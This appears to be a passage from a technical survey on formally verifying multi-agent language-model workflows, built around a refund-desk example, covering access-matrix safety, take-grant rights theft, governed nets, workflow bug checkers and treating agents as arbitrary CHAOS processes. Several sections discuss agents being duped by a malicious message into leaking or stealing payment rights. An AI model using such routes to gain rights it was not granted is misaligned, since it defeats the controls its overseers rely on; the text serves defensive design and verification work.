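The matrix stays fixed in the examples so far, but in many systems agents can change it, for instance by starting a helper and giving it access to a file. A designer then wants to know whether some sequence of permitted changes could give Intake the right to pay.

Harrison and colleagues studied this with a model in which agents change the matrix only by running commands from a fixed list. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a series of basic operations. There are six of these: enter a right into a cell, delete one, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. A command for delegating payments could be

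```
command DELEGATE(owner, helper, tool)
  if own in (owner, tool)
  then enter pay into (helper, tool)
end
```

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a matrix cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. This definition would make almost every useful system unsafe, because an owner can usually share what it owns. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe.

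"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system and every starting access matrix, whether a given permission can spread to a user or program that did not already have it. The proof shows that an access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

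| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| cell *i* of the tape | subject *sᵢ* |
| cell *i* + 1 lies to the right of cell *i* | *sᵢ* has the right "own" over *sᵢ*₊₁ |
| cell *i* contains the symbol *X* | *sᵢ* has the right *X* over itself |
| the machine is in state *q* and reading cell *i* | *sᵢ* has the right *q* over itself |
| the machine reaches an unused cell | a command creates a new subject |

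Suppose the Turing machine, on reading *X* in state *q*, writes *Y*, moves left and enters state *p*. The matching command applies to neighbours *s* and *s*′ if *s* owns *s*′ and *s*′ has the rights *q* and *X* over itself. It deletes these two rights, gives *s*′ the right *Y* over itself and gives *s* the right *p* over itself. At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The machine reaches its final state if and only if the right named after that state appears somewhere in the matrix. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it reaches its final state, so none can determine in general whether the right leaks.

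This theorem concerns whether a right can appear in a new cell anywhere in the matrix. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li prove that it is also undecidable whether a given subject can gain a right over a given object. They also point out that, by the 1976 definition, a right leaks if a subject loses it and gets it back. If a shop suspended Payer's right every night and restored it every morning, each restoration would count as a leak. Tripunitara and Li instead compare later matrices with the starting one, so a restored right does not count.

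The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. The refund desk may be easy to prove safe, since none of its commands enters "pay" anywhere. Harrison and colleagues also give restricted classes of systems for which an algorithm can decide safety, but these are either unrealistic or hard to analyse. If every command performs a single operation, safety is decidable, but then no command can both create a file and make its creator the owner. If no command creates anything, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case. Capping the number of agents therefore makes safety decidable, but deciding it may still take too long in practice.

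### The take-grant model

Lawrence Snyder and others developed the take-grant model in response, to see whether the question becomes easier if the commands are fixed once and for all. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, draws subjects and objects as points in a graph, with each arrow labelled by rights. The right *t* lets a subject take rights from the point at the other end of the arrow, and *g* lets it grant rights to that point. There are four rules:

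| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| take | *x* has *t* over *y*, and *y* has a right over *z* | *x* gets that right over *z* |
| grant | *x* has *g* over *y*, and *x* has a right over *z* | *y* gets that right over *z* |
| create | none | *x* creates a new point and has any rights it likes over it |
| remove | *x* has a right over *y* | *x* gives up that right |

In each case, *x* must be a subject. When every point is a subject, *x* can acquire a right over *z* if and only if some point already has that right and a chain of *t* or *g* arrows, pointing in any direction, connects that point to *x*.

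This is surprising, because *t* seems to work in one direction only. Suppose Payer has *t* over Intake, perhaps so that it can fetch the access it needs to a customer's file. Rights should then be able to pass only from Intake to Payer. But the two agents can reverse the flow in four steps:

1. Intake creates a folder and has *t* and *g* over it.
2. Payer takes from Intake the right *g* over the folder.
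3. Payer grants the folder the right to use the payment tool.
4. Intake takes that right from the folder.

When the graph contains passive objects, the exact condition is longer, but a program can still test it in time proportional to the size of the graph. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* stresses that this holds even though agents can create as many new points as they like. The tradeoff is that a designer can't add further conditions to the rules, such as letting Payer pass on its right only after an approval.

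The test assumes that all subjects cooperate. This is pessimistic for loyal employees but sensible for language models, because a single message may be enough to make one cooperate. Snyder also asks when a right can be stolen, that is, obtained without any original holder granting it. This is possible if the thief can obtain *t* over a holder. The holder may even help with that, and Snyder notes that it "could be duped into participating", as in the confused deputy problem. Snyder also gives a method for finding how many subjects must act for a right to spread, which a designer could use to check whether one compromised agent is enough.

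Bishop adds rules that trace how information can spread even where rights do not. If one subject can write to a place that another can read, the reader can learn what the writer knows. A subject can also learn information through a chain of reads. At the refund desk, the rules connect Payer to Intake through Checker and the Approver, although R3 forbids a direct channel. Bishop's rules identify only possible flows and assume the worst case, so they can't distinguish a copied amount from a copied instruction.

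### Agents that create agents

An agent that can start other agents and write their permissions may turn a small, checkable system into the kind that Harrison and colleagues found no general algorithm could check. The designer can avoid this by restricting how access spreads.

Bishop describes one such class of systems, for which safety is decidable. In these systems, a created agent may never have more rights than its creator, and types of agent may not create each other in a cycle. If a planner can create workers, a worker must not be able to create planners, either directly or through other agents. At the refund desk, Payer could start a helper that looks up account numbers and has only the right to read accounts. The helper could not start a new Payer. Under these rules, Payer could still give a helper the right to pay, so R2 also requires that Payer never be able to pass on "pay".

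It helps if only ordinary software can run the commands that change the matrix. An agent may then ask for a helper, but the software sets the helper's permissions by rules that a person can analyse beforehand.

### Power, permission and obligation

An access matrix treats an approval like writing a file, but when the Approver approves a refund, the shop becomes bound to pay it. Checker is able to type the same words, but doing so would not bind the shop. Legal theorists call the Approver's capacity institutional power, which is the capacity, given by a set of rules, to change what counts as true by performing an act.

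*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) distinguishes power from physical capability, permission and obligation. In its example protocol, a chair assigns a single shared resource, called the floor, to one of several agents that have requested it. The chair has the power to assign the floor to an agent if the floor is free and the agent is the best candidate. The chair has permission to do so only if the agent also has not had the floor the last three times.

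The chair can therefore have the power to do something it is forbidden to do. If it gives the same agent the floor a fourth time, the assignment is valid, but the chair incurs a sanction. Conversely, an agent whose earlier request is still open is permitted to ask again but lacks the power to, so the others ignore the request and don't punish the agent. Cedar's permit and forbid cannot express this difference, because a request refused in Cedar has no effect.

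The shop might want the Approver at the refund desk to consult a colleague before approving more than 500 euros. If the Approver forgets and the customer still gets the money, leaving the shop to take the matter up with the Approver, the rule is about permission, whereas if the approval is void, the rule is about power. The English sentence "the Approver may not approve more than 500 euros alone" could mean either.

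Artikis writes the rules in an action language called C+, which defines a system of states and transitions. A program called the Causal Calculator can then check, for example, that a forbidden assignment always leads to a sanction. The agents can also change some rules while the protocol is running. In the example, three rules are adjustable, with four, three and two possible settings, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions of the protocol. A change takes effect if an agent with the power to propose it does so, another agent seconds it and nobody objects. If nobody seconds the proposal, the others ignore it. If an agent objects to a seconded proposal, the agents argue about it and then vote. A designer can check all 24 versions beforehand and exclude inconsistent ones by giving no agent the power to propose them.

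### Organisations as specifications

Other researchers specify a whole organisation without fixing which agents will join it. In an electronic institution, agents meet in scenes, each with its own roles and permitted dialogue, and a graph specifies how agents move between scenes. Each outside agent communicates through a governor, an institution-supplied program that passes on only the messages allowed in the current scene. For the refund desk, one scene could cover the customer's claim and another the approval.

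Moise+, by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, describes an organisation in three parts. The structural part defines roles, groups, links such as authority and communication, and how many agents may hold each role. The functional part breaks goals down into plans and groups the goals into missions. The third part connects the other two by stating which roles may or must commit to which missions. For example, the Approver could be obliged to commit to the mission "Decide on every report within five days". A prompt that describes a role usually mixes these three parts.

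*LAMAS*, by Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues, applies the idea to language models. Each position in the organisation has permissions, obligations, roles and protocols, which a program called a position agent supervises. A member agent, which may be a language model, a human or ordinary software, does the work. The organisation treats the member as a black box and can replace it without changing the position. The organisation can also use reinforcement learning to change its own structure while it runs, which makes it harder to know in advance what any position will permit. The paper presents an architecture and does not test whether language models keep to their positions.

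### Governed nets

A specification can give an agent a power or duty without ensuring that the agent can act on it. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, a paper from October 2026, offers a way to find such mismatches. It uses a governed net, which combines a plain Petri net with a record of who currently has which powers and duties.

Formally, a governed net is a tuple (*N*, *m_A*, Π, *M*₀). *N* is a Petri net with initial marking *M*₀, and *m_A*(*t*) is the set of agents capable of firing the transition *t*. The policy Π lists which powers and duties begin or end when a transition fires. The state of the system is a pair (*M*, *I*), where *M* is the marking and *I* is the set of powers and duties now in force. When *t* fires, the marking changes by the usual rule, and the new set is

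*I*′ = (*I* \ Deact(*t*)) ∪ Act(*t*),

where Deact(*t*) contains what *t* ends and Act(*t*) what it begins. The definitions that matter are these:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ability | agent *a* can fire *t* now, because *a* is in *m_A*(*t*) and *t* is enabled in *M* |
| power | *I* contains a power of *a* that covers *t* |
| operational groundedness | for every power and duty in *I*, its holder can fire a transition it covers, now or in some later marking |
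| legitimacy | every present ability of every agent is covered by a power of that agent |

A state is aligned if it is both grounded and legitimate. In the paper's example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell. The owner can instruct the broker to sell or terminate the arrangement. A creditor can have the broker declared bankrupt and then seize the goods. At the start, the broker has the power to sell, the owner has the powers to instruct and terminate, and the creditor has the power to start the bankruptcy. The policy then works as follows:

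| Event | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| instruct | broker's duty to sell | owner's power to instruct |
| sell | | broker's duty to sell |
| terminate | | broker's power to sell, owner's power to terminate |
| bankrupt | creditor's power to seize | broker's power to sell, creditor's power to start the bankruptcy |
| seize | | creditor's power to seize |

The order of events can produce three kinds of mismatch, even though each line looks reasonable. If the broker goes bankrupt after the owner instructs it, it loses the power to sell, but the goods are still in the shop and nothing in the net prevents the sale, so the broker can still sell them without authority. If the broker sells the goods in the normal way, it keeps the power to sell although nothing is left to sell. If the creditor seizes the goods after the owner's instruction, the broker still has a duty to sell them, which it can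 no longer meet. Termination after the instruction seems to leave the same duty in place, since the policy does not end it.

None of these requires anyone to break a rule. A designer can find them before the system runs by generating every reachable pair (*M*, *I*) and testing both conditions on each.

The policy only updates the record and never disables an action, so it does not affect which markings are reachable. If a repair must not give anyone new powers or abilities, the designer has to fix an ability without authority by changing the net, because no edit to the record can remove an ability. For an unusable power or an impossible duty, the designer changes the policy so that the power or duty ends at the right moment. In the example, the repaired net makes bankruptcy use up the token that allows the sale, and the repaired policy makes a sale end the power to sell. The repaired system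 must also still allow the outcomes the designer wanted, because a net that allows no actions at all also counts as perfectly aligned.

### Withdrawing the Approver's mandate

Suppose the Approver has approved claim 17, for 40 euros, but the Payer has not yet paid it, and claim 18 is still waiting for a decision. The shop's manager then withdraws the Approver's mandate. Is claim 17 still payable?

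R1 does not block the payment, because it requires only a prior approval of the same request and amount, which was given. Governed nets use plain tokens, so to apply the alignment test we write each claim's steps as separate transitions. Approving claim 17 gives Payer the power and the duty to pay it, and paying ends both. The result then depends on the withdrawal's effects, and each row of the table adds one effect to those above it.

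| Effect of the withdrawal | Payer is able to pay 17 | Payer has the power | Payer has the duty | Result for claim 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends the Approver's powers | yes | yes | yes | aligned |
| ends Payer's power to pay 17 | yes | no | yes | ability without authority |
| moves claim 17 from ToPayer back to ToApprover | no | no | yes | duty that Payer cannot meet |
| ends Payer's duty to pay 17 | no | no | no | aligned |

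The top and bottom rows are both consistent, so the test cannot be used to choose between them. In the top row, an approval stays valid after the Approver leaves, as a contract signed by a former manager usually does. A shop that trusted the Approver until today would probably choose this. In the bottom row, the withdrawal cancels every approval that the shop has not yet paid, which a shop that had discovered fraud would probably prefer. The two middle rows show what happens if the shop wants to cancel those approvals but makes only some of the necessary changes. The change to the net also affects the earlier proof of R1, which relied on a log of approvals. The withdrawal must remove claim 17 from that log, or the invariant fails.

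Even in the top row, the Approver no longer has the power to approve claim 18 but is still able to, because the agent's token is still on Staff. Removing the token corrects this. In a running system, that means cancelling the Approver's login, since changing an organisation chart doesn't change what the software accepts. Claim 18 then waits until the shop appoints a new Approver. If the net has no transition for that appointment, the claim waits forever and R5 fails, even though the state is aligned.

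If the net does have such a transition, the result in the third row changes. Payer's duty then counts as grounded, because a new Approver might approve claim 17 again, leading to a later marking in which Payer could pay. Groundedness requires only that the duty could be met in some possible future. Here that future depends on the manager and the new Approver, and Payer can do nothing to bring it about.

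## How much detail can a specification carry and still be written and checked?

A description of the refund desk can include amounts, channels, permissions, powers and duties. Each added detail multiplies the number of states that a program may have to search, and someone has to write it correctly.

### Counting the states

Each request is in one of six stages, so *n* distinguishable requests have 6ⁿ combinations of stages, which is 36 for two requests and 60,466,176 for ten. A program that examines a million states per second needs about a minute for ten requests. If the state also includes each request's amount, from 1 to 1,000 euros, ten requests have 6,000¹⁰ combinations, or about 6 × 10³⁷, and the same program would need about 2 × 10²⁴ years. This growth, called state explosion, affects every method that lists states, including the reachability graph of a Petri net and FDR's search.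 Using a place invariant avoids the problem but requires someone to find the invariant.

Symmetry reduces the number of states to check. All ten requests follow the same rules, so swapping request numbers 17 and 18 throughout a valid run gives another valid run. A program can therefore treat states that differ only by such swaps as one state, and track only how many requests are in each stage. There are (*n* + 5)! / (*n*! × 5!) ways to distribute *n* requests over six stages, or 3,003 for ten requests. For a hundred requests there are about 97 million, compared with 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ if the requests are distinguishable. The designer has to confirm that the symmetry exists. If Payer always paid the lowest-numbered request first, for example, swapping two numbers could make a valid run invalid.

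Counts alone are not enough, however, because they don't show which requests were paid. Suppose Approver approves requests 17 and 18, and Payer pays 17 twice but never pays 18. The totals are two approvals and two payments, the same as if Payer had paid each request once. With counts, R4 weakens to "no more payments than requests" and R1 to "no more payments than approvals". R5 has a similar problem, because one request at a busy desk can wait forever while the number of paid requests keeps rising.

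A better solution is to track one request by number and count only how many of the other nine are in each state. This gives 6 × 2,002 = 12,012 states, and by symmetry a result for the tracked request holds for all ten.

Data abstraction does the same for amounts by replacing many values with a few. The desk only copies and compares amounts, so R1 needs just two values, a chosen amount *x* and "any other". If Payer can pay *x* after an approval of a different amount, the search will find it, and the same argument holds for any *x*. Using two values doubles the total to 24,024.

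The grouping of values has to suit the rule. To check a limit of 500 euros on Payer, the values "up to 500" and "over 500" are enough. But they are not enough to check payments against approved amounts. Since 40 and 400 are both "up to 500", a payment of 400 euros after an approval of 40 would look correct.

| What the state records | States for ten requests | R1 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
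| stage and amount of every request | about 6 × 10³⁷ | yes | yes | yes |
| stage of every request | 60,466,176 | without the amount | yes | yes |
| number of requests in each stage | 3,003 | totals only | totals only | no |
| stage of one request, counts for the rest | 12,012 | without the amount | yes | yes |
| the same, with two possible amounts for the followed request | 24,024 | yes | yes | yes |

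The table leaves out R2 and R3 because they concern who acts and who writes to whom. Every row can express them, as long as each event names the agents involved.

Hierarchy, with *report* standing for Checker's whole policy search, reduces the number of states only if each procedure is checked separately against its interface and the larger model uses only the interface. If Intake, Checker and Payer each had an internal procedure with ten states, the combined system could have 24,024 × 1,000 states, or about 24 million, while checking the procedures separately would take roughly 24,024 + 30. The upper level can still express all five rules. But R1 to R4 hold for the real desk only if no internal procedure can pay or send messages that the interface omits, and R5 holds only if every procedure finishes, which the upper level can't check because it doesn't show when a policy search hangs.

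A shorter specification is not necessarily quicker to check. In *Guidelines for Producing Concise LNT Models*, Garavel (2026) cut a model of the Algorand blockchain's consensus protocol from 705 lines to 212. The model is written in LNT, a process language with ordinary loops and variables. Much of the reduction came from using one parameterised description for honest and malicious nodes instead of two separate ones. For a network of four honest nodes, though, the number of states fell only from 24,230 to 20,905, and the change that halved the text slightly increased that number. Garavel used a program to confirm that all the versions are strongly bisimilar, so the cuts made the model easier to read without altering its behaviour.

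### Can every request finish?

Research on business processes has a standard test of whether a process can always finish. It uses workflow nets, a kind of Petri net that Wil van der Aalst introduced in the 1990s, with one place where a case starts and one where it ends. A workflow net is sound if it meets three conditions:

- From every reachable marking, the case can still reach the end.
- When a token reaches the end, no other tokens remain.
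- Every transition can fire in some run.

For a single request, the refund desk becomes a workflow net if we leave out Staff and Log and add two transitions to a place called Closed, one from Refused and one from Paid. We leave out Log because its copy of the approved claim would remain after the case ended. The resulting net is sound, but adding the 500-euro limit on Payer makes it unsound because larger approved claims never reach Closed.

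Soundness does not imply R1, because a desk that paid every request on arrival, without asking anyone, would still be sound. It does not imply R5 either, because the Approver may never decide.

### Sending work back

Agents built on language models often fail and retry, and a later agent may find that an earlier one did its work badly. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies graphs in which each step has a limited number of attempts and a separate check, rather than the agent, decides whether the step succeeded. A repair edge lets a failed step send the work back to an earlier one. The earlier step and everything after it then run again, with their attempt limits reset.

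In a Petri net, a place could hold one token for each attempt a step has used. A repair would empty that place at once, however many tokens it held. An arc that does this is called a reset arc, and it changes which questions a program can always answer:

| Question | Ordinary net | Net with reset arcs |
|---|---|---|
| Termination: does every run stop? | decidable | decidable |
| Coverability: can a marking with at least these tokens occur? | decidable | decidable |
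| Reachability: can exactly this marking occur? | decidable | undecidable |
| Boundedness: is there a limit on the number of tokens? | decidable | undecidable |
| Soundness | decidable | undecidable |

R4 is decidable. It fails if two or more tokens with the same number can be on Paid at once, which is a coverability question. Soundness, by contrast, requires that nothing be left over at the end, so checking it involves an exact marking.

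The undecidable cases involve nets whose places can hold any number of tokens. When every budget is fixed, each counter has a maximum, so there are finitely many combinations of counter values and a search could in principle settle any single graph. Undecidability is therefore less of an obstacle here than Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest. They argue more convincingly that, in practice, an operator about to start a run needs to know how much work it may cause, not only that it will stop.

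Their theorem shows that if step *v* may make *m*ᵥ attempts and the whole run may use at most *R* repair rounds, the total number of attempts is at most (*R* + 1) × Σ*m*ᵥ. For example, a desk with four steps, three attempts per step and two repair rounds can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. The proof tracks the repair rounds left and the attempts left in the current round. A repair raises the attempts left but always lowers the rounds left, so the process cannot continue forever.

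This works only if *R* is a single limit for the whole run. If Approver and Payer could each send a claim back to Checker twice, and each repair restored the other's allowance, the claim could circulate forever without either of them reaching the limit. The count must also survive a crash, so the software reads it from a permanent log. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard, their test ran without end instead of failing.

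The bound assumes that every model call returns, and it excludes runs waiting for a human. It also doesn't guarantee R4. If the desk had a step after the payment, such as sending a receipt, and a failure there sent the claim back to Checker, the desk would run the payment step again. A designer should either avoid repair edges that lead back past a payment or have the payment tool reject any request number it has already paid.

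### Any number of agents

A shop with many customers may run several copies of each agent. Checking the desk with one, two and three Payers does not in general prove anything about four. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite systems, whether a property holds at every size. Their proof resembles the one about access matrices. The system of size *n* simulates a Turing machine for *n* steps, so some size reaches the bad state if and only if the machine halts.

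Some families still have a cutoff, a size *c* where if a property of a given kind holds at every size up to *c*, it holds at all sizes. In 1995, Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found small cutoffs for rings of identical processes that pass a token around.

Suppose, for example, that several Payers at the refund desk read the same inbox, each remembers only its own payments, and none affects what the others can do. A single Payer would never pay a claim twice, but two Payers might each pay claim 17. A double payment consists of two events, so it involves at most two Payers and could still happen without the others. Two is therefore a cutoff for R4, and a designer who tested only one Payer would miss the problem.

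The two place invariants for the coloured net need no cutoff. Neither involves Staff, so R1 and R4 hold for any number of Payers. But both depend on each claim being a single token. If a real inbox delivers the same message to two Payers, the net no longer describes the desk.

### Which details find bugs?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 issue reports from 13 open-source frameworks for building agent workflows. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, which are defects in how the steps work together, rather than faulty installations or poor model answers. They judged that about three quarters of these bugs could not be seen from the graph of steps and connections alone. For example, when two steps write to the same field in parallel, the graph looks the same whether the field combines both values or keeps only the last one.

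The bugs fall into six categories. The examples here apply them to the refund desk:

| Category | Defect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | a step never gets what it needs to start, or a loop has no exit | Intake and Checker ask each other for clarification forever |
| Broken data handoffs | a step sends data of a type that the next step does not accept | Checker sends a sentence where the Approver's form needs a number |
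| Misrouted dispatch | a route leads to a missing step or a dead end | approvals go to "Payment", but the step's name is "Payer" |
| Corrupted shared state | steps overwrite each other's data or read it too early | two Checkers store their reports in one field, and one report disappears |
| Unwired subflows | a nested workflow lacks an input it requires | the policy search starts without a request number |
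| Role and interrupt violations | a step has tools its role should not have, or the workflow consults a human at the wrong point | the desk asks the Approver before Checker has reported |

Chen and colleagues describe one such bug, a loop between agents that ran up a $47,000 bill for model calls. In their reconstruction, a verifying step always returns control to an analysing step, and the framework accepts the workflow without an error.

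The tool APSIS translates a workflow's code into a labeled graph. The labels record which inputs a step requires, how a shared field combines parallel values and what a step's role permits. APSIS then searches the graph for 12 patterns of known bugs. Because it compares patterns instead of listing states, the extra detail adds little running time, and APSIS takes 0.7 seconds on a typical workflow.

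The benchmark has 135 buggy workflows, each paired with its corrected version. APSIS found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The frameworks' own validators found none. Three language models asked to judge the same workflows found 77 to 88% of the bugs, but also flagged 49 to 67% of the corrected versions. With only the structural patterns, APSIS found 50% of the bugs; the labels accounted for another 46 bugs. That 50% is higher than one would expect if three quarters of bugs were invisible in the graph, possibly because the structural patterns also check data types.

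Chen and colleagues limited the benchmark to bugs that leave some sign in the workflow before it runs, so the figures apply only to those bugs. The test on software in use is more convincing. APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 projects, and by the time of the paper the maintainers had fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One of the 36 was in an example workflow from NVIDIA, where parallel steps wrote their summaries to a list with no rule for merging them.

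*Agentproof*, which Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built for four frameworks, keeps less detail. It extracts a graph whose nodes have a kind, such as "tool", "router" or "human", and makes six structural checks:

- The workflow can reach every exit.
- Every step it can reach has a path to an exit.
- No step is a dead end.
- Every connection out of a router is conditional.
- A human step exists.
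- Every tool step names its tool.

It also checks rules about the order of events by turning each rule into a small automaton and searching all pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. This takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

The check for a human step passes even if that step comes after the payment. A stricter option removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. At the refund desk, this would detect any path to the payment tool that avoids the Approver. It would miss a path from a refusal to a payment, because that path passes through the Approver. The stricter option also cannot compare amounts.

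Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows to test Agentproof. Of these, 27% had structural defects and 55% lacked a required human step, but they warn that the percentages do not show how common such defects are. Agentproof's graph has no labels for required inputs or merge rules, so Agentproof would probably miss many of the bugs that APSIS finds.

### Translating rules from ordinary language

APSIS and Agentproof check for things that would be defects in almost any workflow. A rule such as R1 is specific to one shop, so the shop has to write it, probably starting from an English sentence. Language models can translate such sentences into a formal language, but a well-formed translation may have the wrong meaning.

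*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that this step is the bottleneck. Its main evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark of translations into PDDL, a language that describes a planning problem by its objects, starting facts and goal. GPT-4o wrote well-formed PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These results come from a single benchmark, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

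Much newer models still often write valid specifications with the wrong meaning. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 translate 375 sets of requirements into Cedar. Both wrote valid policies in over 97% of cases, but only 33.6% and 30.7% of the policies, respectively, passed every check of their meaning. A typical error involves a rule that finance managers may pay only during business hours and only for approved invoices, with the approval requirement waived for requests from the company network. A model may write this exception as a separate permission without the business-hours limit, which lets managers on that network also pay at night.

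Several groups have therefore added a checker that gives the model feedback. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) splits the requirements into sentences. A model translates each sentence into a small condition, which a person or another model approves. Software then combines the conditions into a floor, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the most that it may allow. A model writes the policy only after these limits are set. If a check fails, the model receives an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, along with an example of a request that the policy decides wrongly.

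Using GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar produced policies that allowed exactly the same requests as an independently produced correct policy in 178 of 200 test cases. GPT-6-Luna got 132 right when it wrote the policies directly. In a separate test of 100 tasks with fixed targets, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 85 in one attempt without seeing the targets, 94 with the checker's raw output, and all 100 with AutoCedar's directions.

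The 66% for direct translation is about twice what Zhou and colleagues found for stronger models, but the two tests used different cases and standards. RAISE's checks come from floors and ceilings that AutoCedar generated, and about one in ten of these excluded the correct policy in Vatsa and colleagues' own test. Some of the failures in RAISE may therefore be errors in the checks, though probably not most.

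RAISE used the checker during training. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model first on verified policies, then on descriptions of the model's own failed checks. The model then passed every check in 46.9% of test cases without access to a checker. These cases came from the same 44 domains as the training cases, which gave it an advantage over the general models.

*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated descriptions of 40 systems into CSP#, a variant of the process algebra CSP. Users supplied about three requirements per system, each consisting of a property to check and the expected answer. Language models working alone produced specifications that met all the requirements for 37.5 to 52.5% of the systems. A separate planning step raised the share to 75%, and up to five rounds of repair based on the checker's counterexamples raised it to 100%. A specification that meets three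 requirements may still misdescribe the system in other ways.

### What a checker cannot catch

In AutoCedar's completed runs, all 19 wrong policies had passed every check, and in each case the floor or the ceiling was itself wrong. A checker can show that a policy matches the target, but someone who knows what people meant has to judge whether the target is right.

Errors can enter even earlier, in the vocabulary. Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who lets band members download an unreleased album. If the vocabulary records only that a user has the role "band member", members of every band can download it. No later check can detect this, because the vocabulary doesn't distinguish one band from another. The role "approver" would cause the same problem at the refund desk in a chain of shops where each manager may approve refunds for only one branch.

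Repairing a model can also make it less accurate. In one of PAT-Agent's examples, the checker found that a car could start driving after its owner had got out, and the suggested repair added a condition that the owner be inside. That repair is right if the model is a design for a new car. But if the model describes an existing car without that safeguard, the repaired model will pass the check even though the real car can still start driving without its owner.

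Ordinary policy documents also contain many more rules than the refund desk has. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for medical record agents into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the rules by hand. A checker rejects syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect, and a second language model judges whether the meaning is right. On recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the policies blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record. The study measured how much the policies cover, not whether each block was correct, so the policies may have caught 89 violations or may forbid nearly all changes.

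A mistranslation of the refund desk's most important rule could go undetected. Suppose the shop writes "no payment without approval", and a model translates this as "each pay(*r*, *a*) comes after an approve(*r*, *b*)". The formula is well formed, contradicts no other rule and forbids some traces, so it passes the usual tests. But it doesn't require the two amounts to match, so it allows approve(17, 40) followed by pay(17, 400). The shop's manager might not see the problem in the formula but would almost certainly see it in that trace. A designer can therefore have the checker produce short traces that a rule allows and ask the manager about each one.

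## What can be proved about agents whose behaviour is unknown?

A correctly translated rule still has to hold for the desk itself, where Intake, Checker and Payer are learned policies. The CSP description modelled each as a short process, but nobody can write such a process for a language model and know that it is accurate.

One obstacle is that the input is open text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so a table of its responses would be finite but impossible to write. The output is usually sampled, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. The response also depends on everything in the model's context, which may include notes from weeks earlier. The shop may also replace the model, which would make any description of the old one out of date.

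The standard way round this is to stop describing the agent and prove only what holds for every possible agent.

### An agent that may do anything

CSP has a process for this purpose, called CHAOS. For a set of events *A*,

CHAOS(*A*) = STOP ⊓ (□ₓ *x* → CHAOS(*A*)),

where *x* ranges over *A*. At every moment, this process either stops for good or accepts any event in *A* that the other processes allow, and nothing outside it determines which. (Some textbooks give the same name to a still worse process, which may also run silently forever.)

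Suppose the desk meets a safety property with CHAOS in Payer's place. It then meets the property with any policy in that place, for the following reasons:

1. Let *P* be Payer's actual policy and *A* its alphabet. Every trace of *P* is a finite sequence of events from *A*. CHAOS(*A*) has all such sequences among its traces, so *P* trace-refines CHAOS(*A*).
2. Let REST be the other processes at the desk. A sequence *s* is a trace of *P* ∥ REST exactly when its events from *A* form a trace of *P* and its events from REST's alphabet form a trace of REST.
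3. Take any trace *s* of *P* ∥ REST. By step 1, its events from *A* also form a trace of CHAOS(*A*), and REST has not changed. So *s* is a trace of CHAOS(*A*) ∥ REST as well.
4. No trace of CHAOS(*A*) ∥ REST violates the property, so *s* doesn't either.

A designer can repeat these steps for Checker and Intake, one at a time. The steps don't depend on how *P* chooses its events, so they still work if *P* samples its outputs, has a long memory, follows a malicious instruction in a customer's message or is replaced by a newer model. They would also work for the human Approver, whose responses nobody can list either.

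If the check fails, some policy could produce the counterexample, because for any finite sequence of events there is a program that performs it. The check therefore passes exactly when the property holds for every policy with this alphabet.

### The five rules with unknown agents

Suppose first that the shop relies on Payer to check approvals. The payment tool carries out whatever Payer requests, and the desk is

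CHAOS(receive, forward) ∥ CHAOS(forward, report) ∥ APPROVER ∥ CHAOS(approve, pay).

R2 and R3 still hold, because they depend only on the alphabets, which have not changed. R1 fails on the one-event trace pay(17, 400), because nothing requires an approval first. R4 fails on the trace pay(17, 40), pay(17, 40).

Now let the payment tool do the checking. It becomes a fifth process, with a set *S* of approved claims and a set *D* of request numbers already paid, both empty at the start:

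TOOL(*S*, *D*) = approve?(*r*, *a*) → TOOL(*S* ∪ {(*r*, *a*)}, *D*) □ pay?(*r*, *a*) → TOOL(*S*, *D* ∪ {*r*}),

where the tool accepts pay(*r*, *a*) only if (*r*, *a*) is in *S* and *r* is not in *D*. Since pay is now in the alphabets of both Payer and the tool, it happens only if both take part.

R1 holds because a claim enters *S* only through an approve event with the same number and amount. R4 holds because a number that has entered *D* never leaves it. Neither argument depends on how Payer, Checker or Intake behaves. Both require the real tool to look up a claim and record its payment in one indivisible step, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could each find request 17 unpaid.

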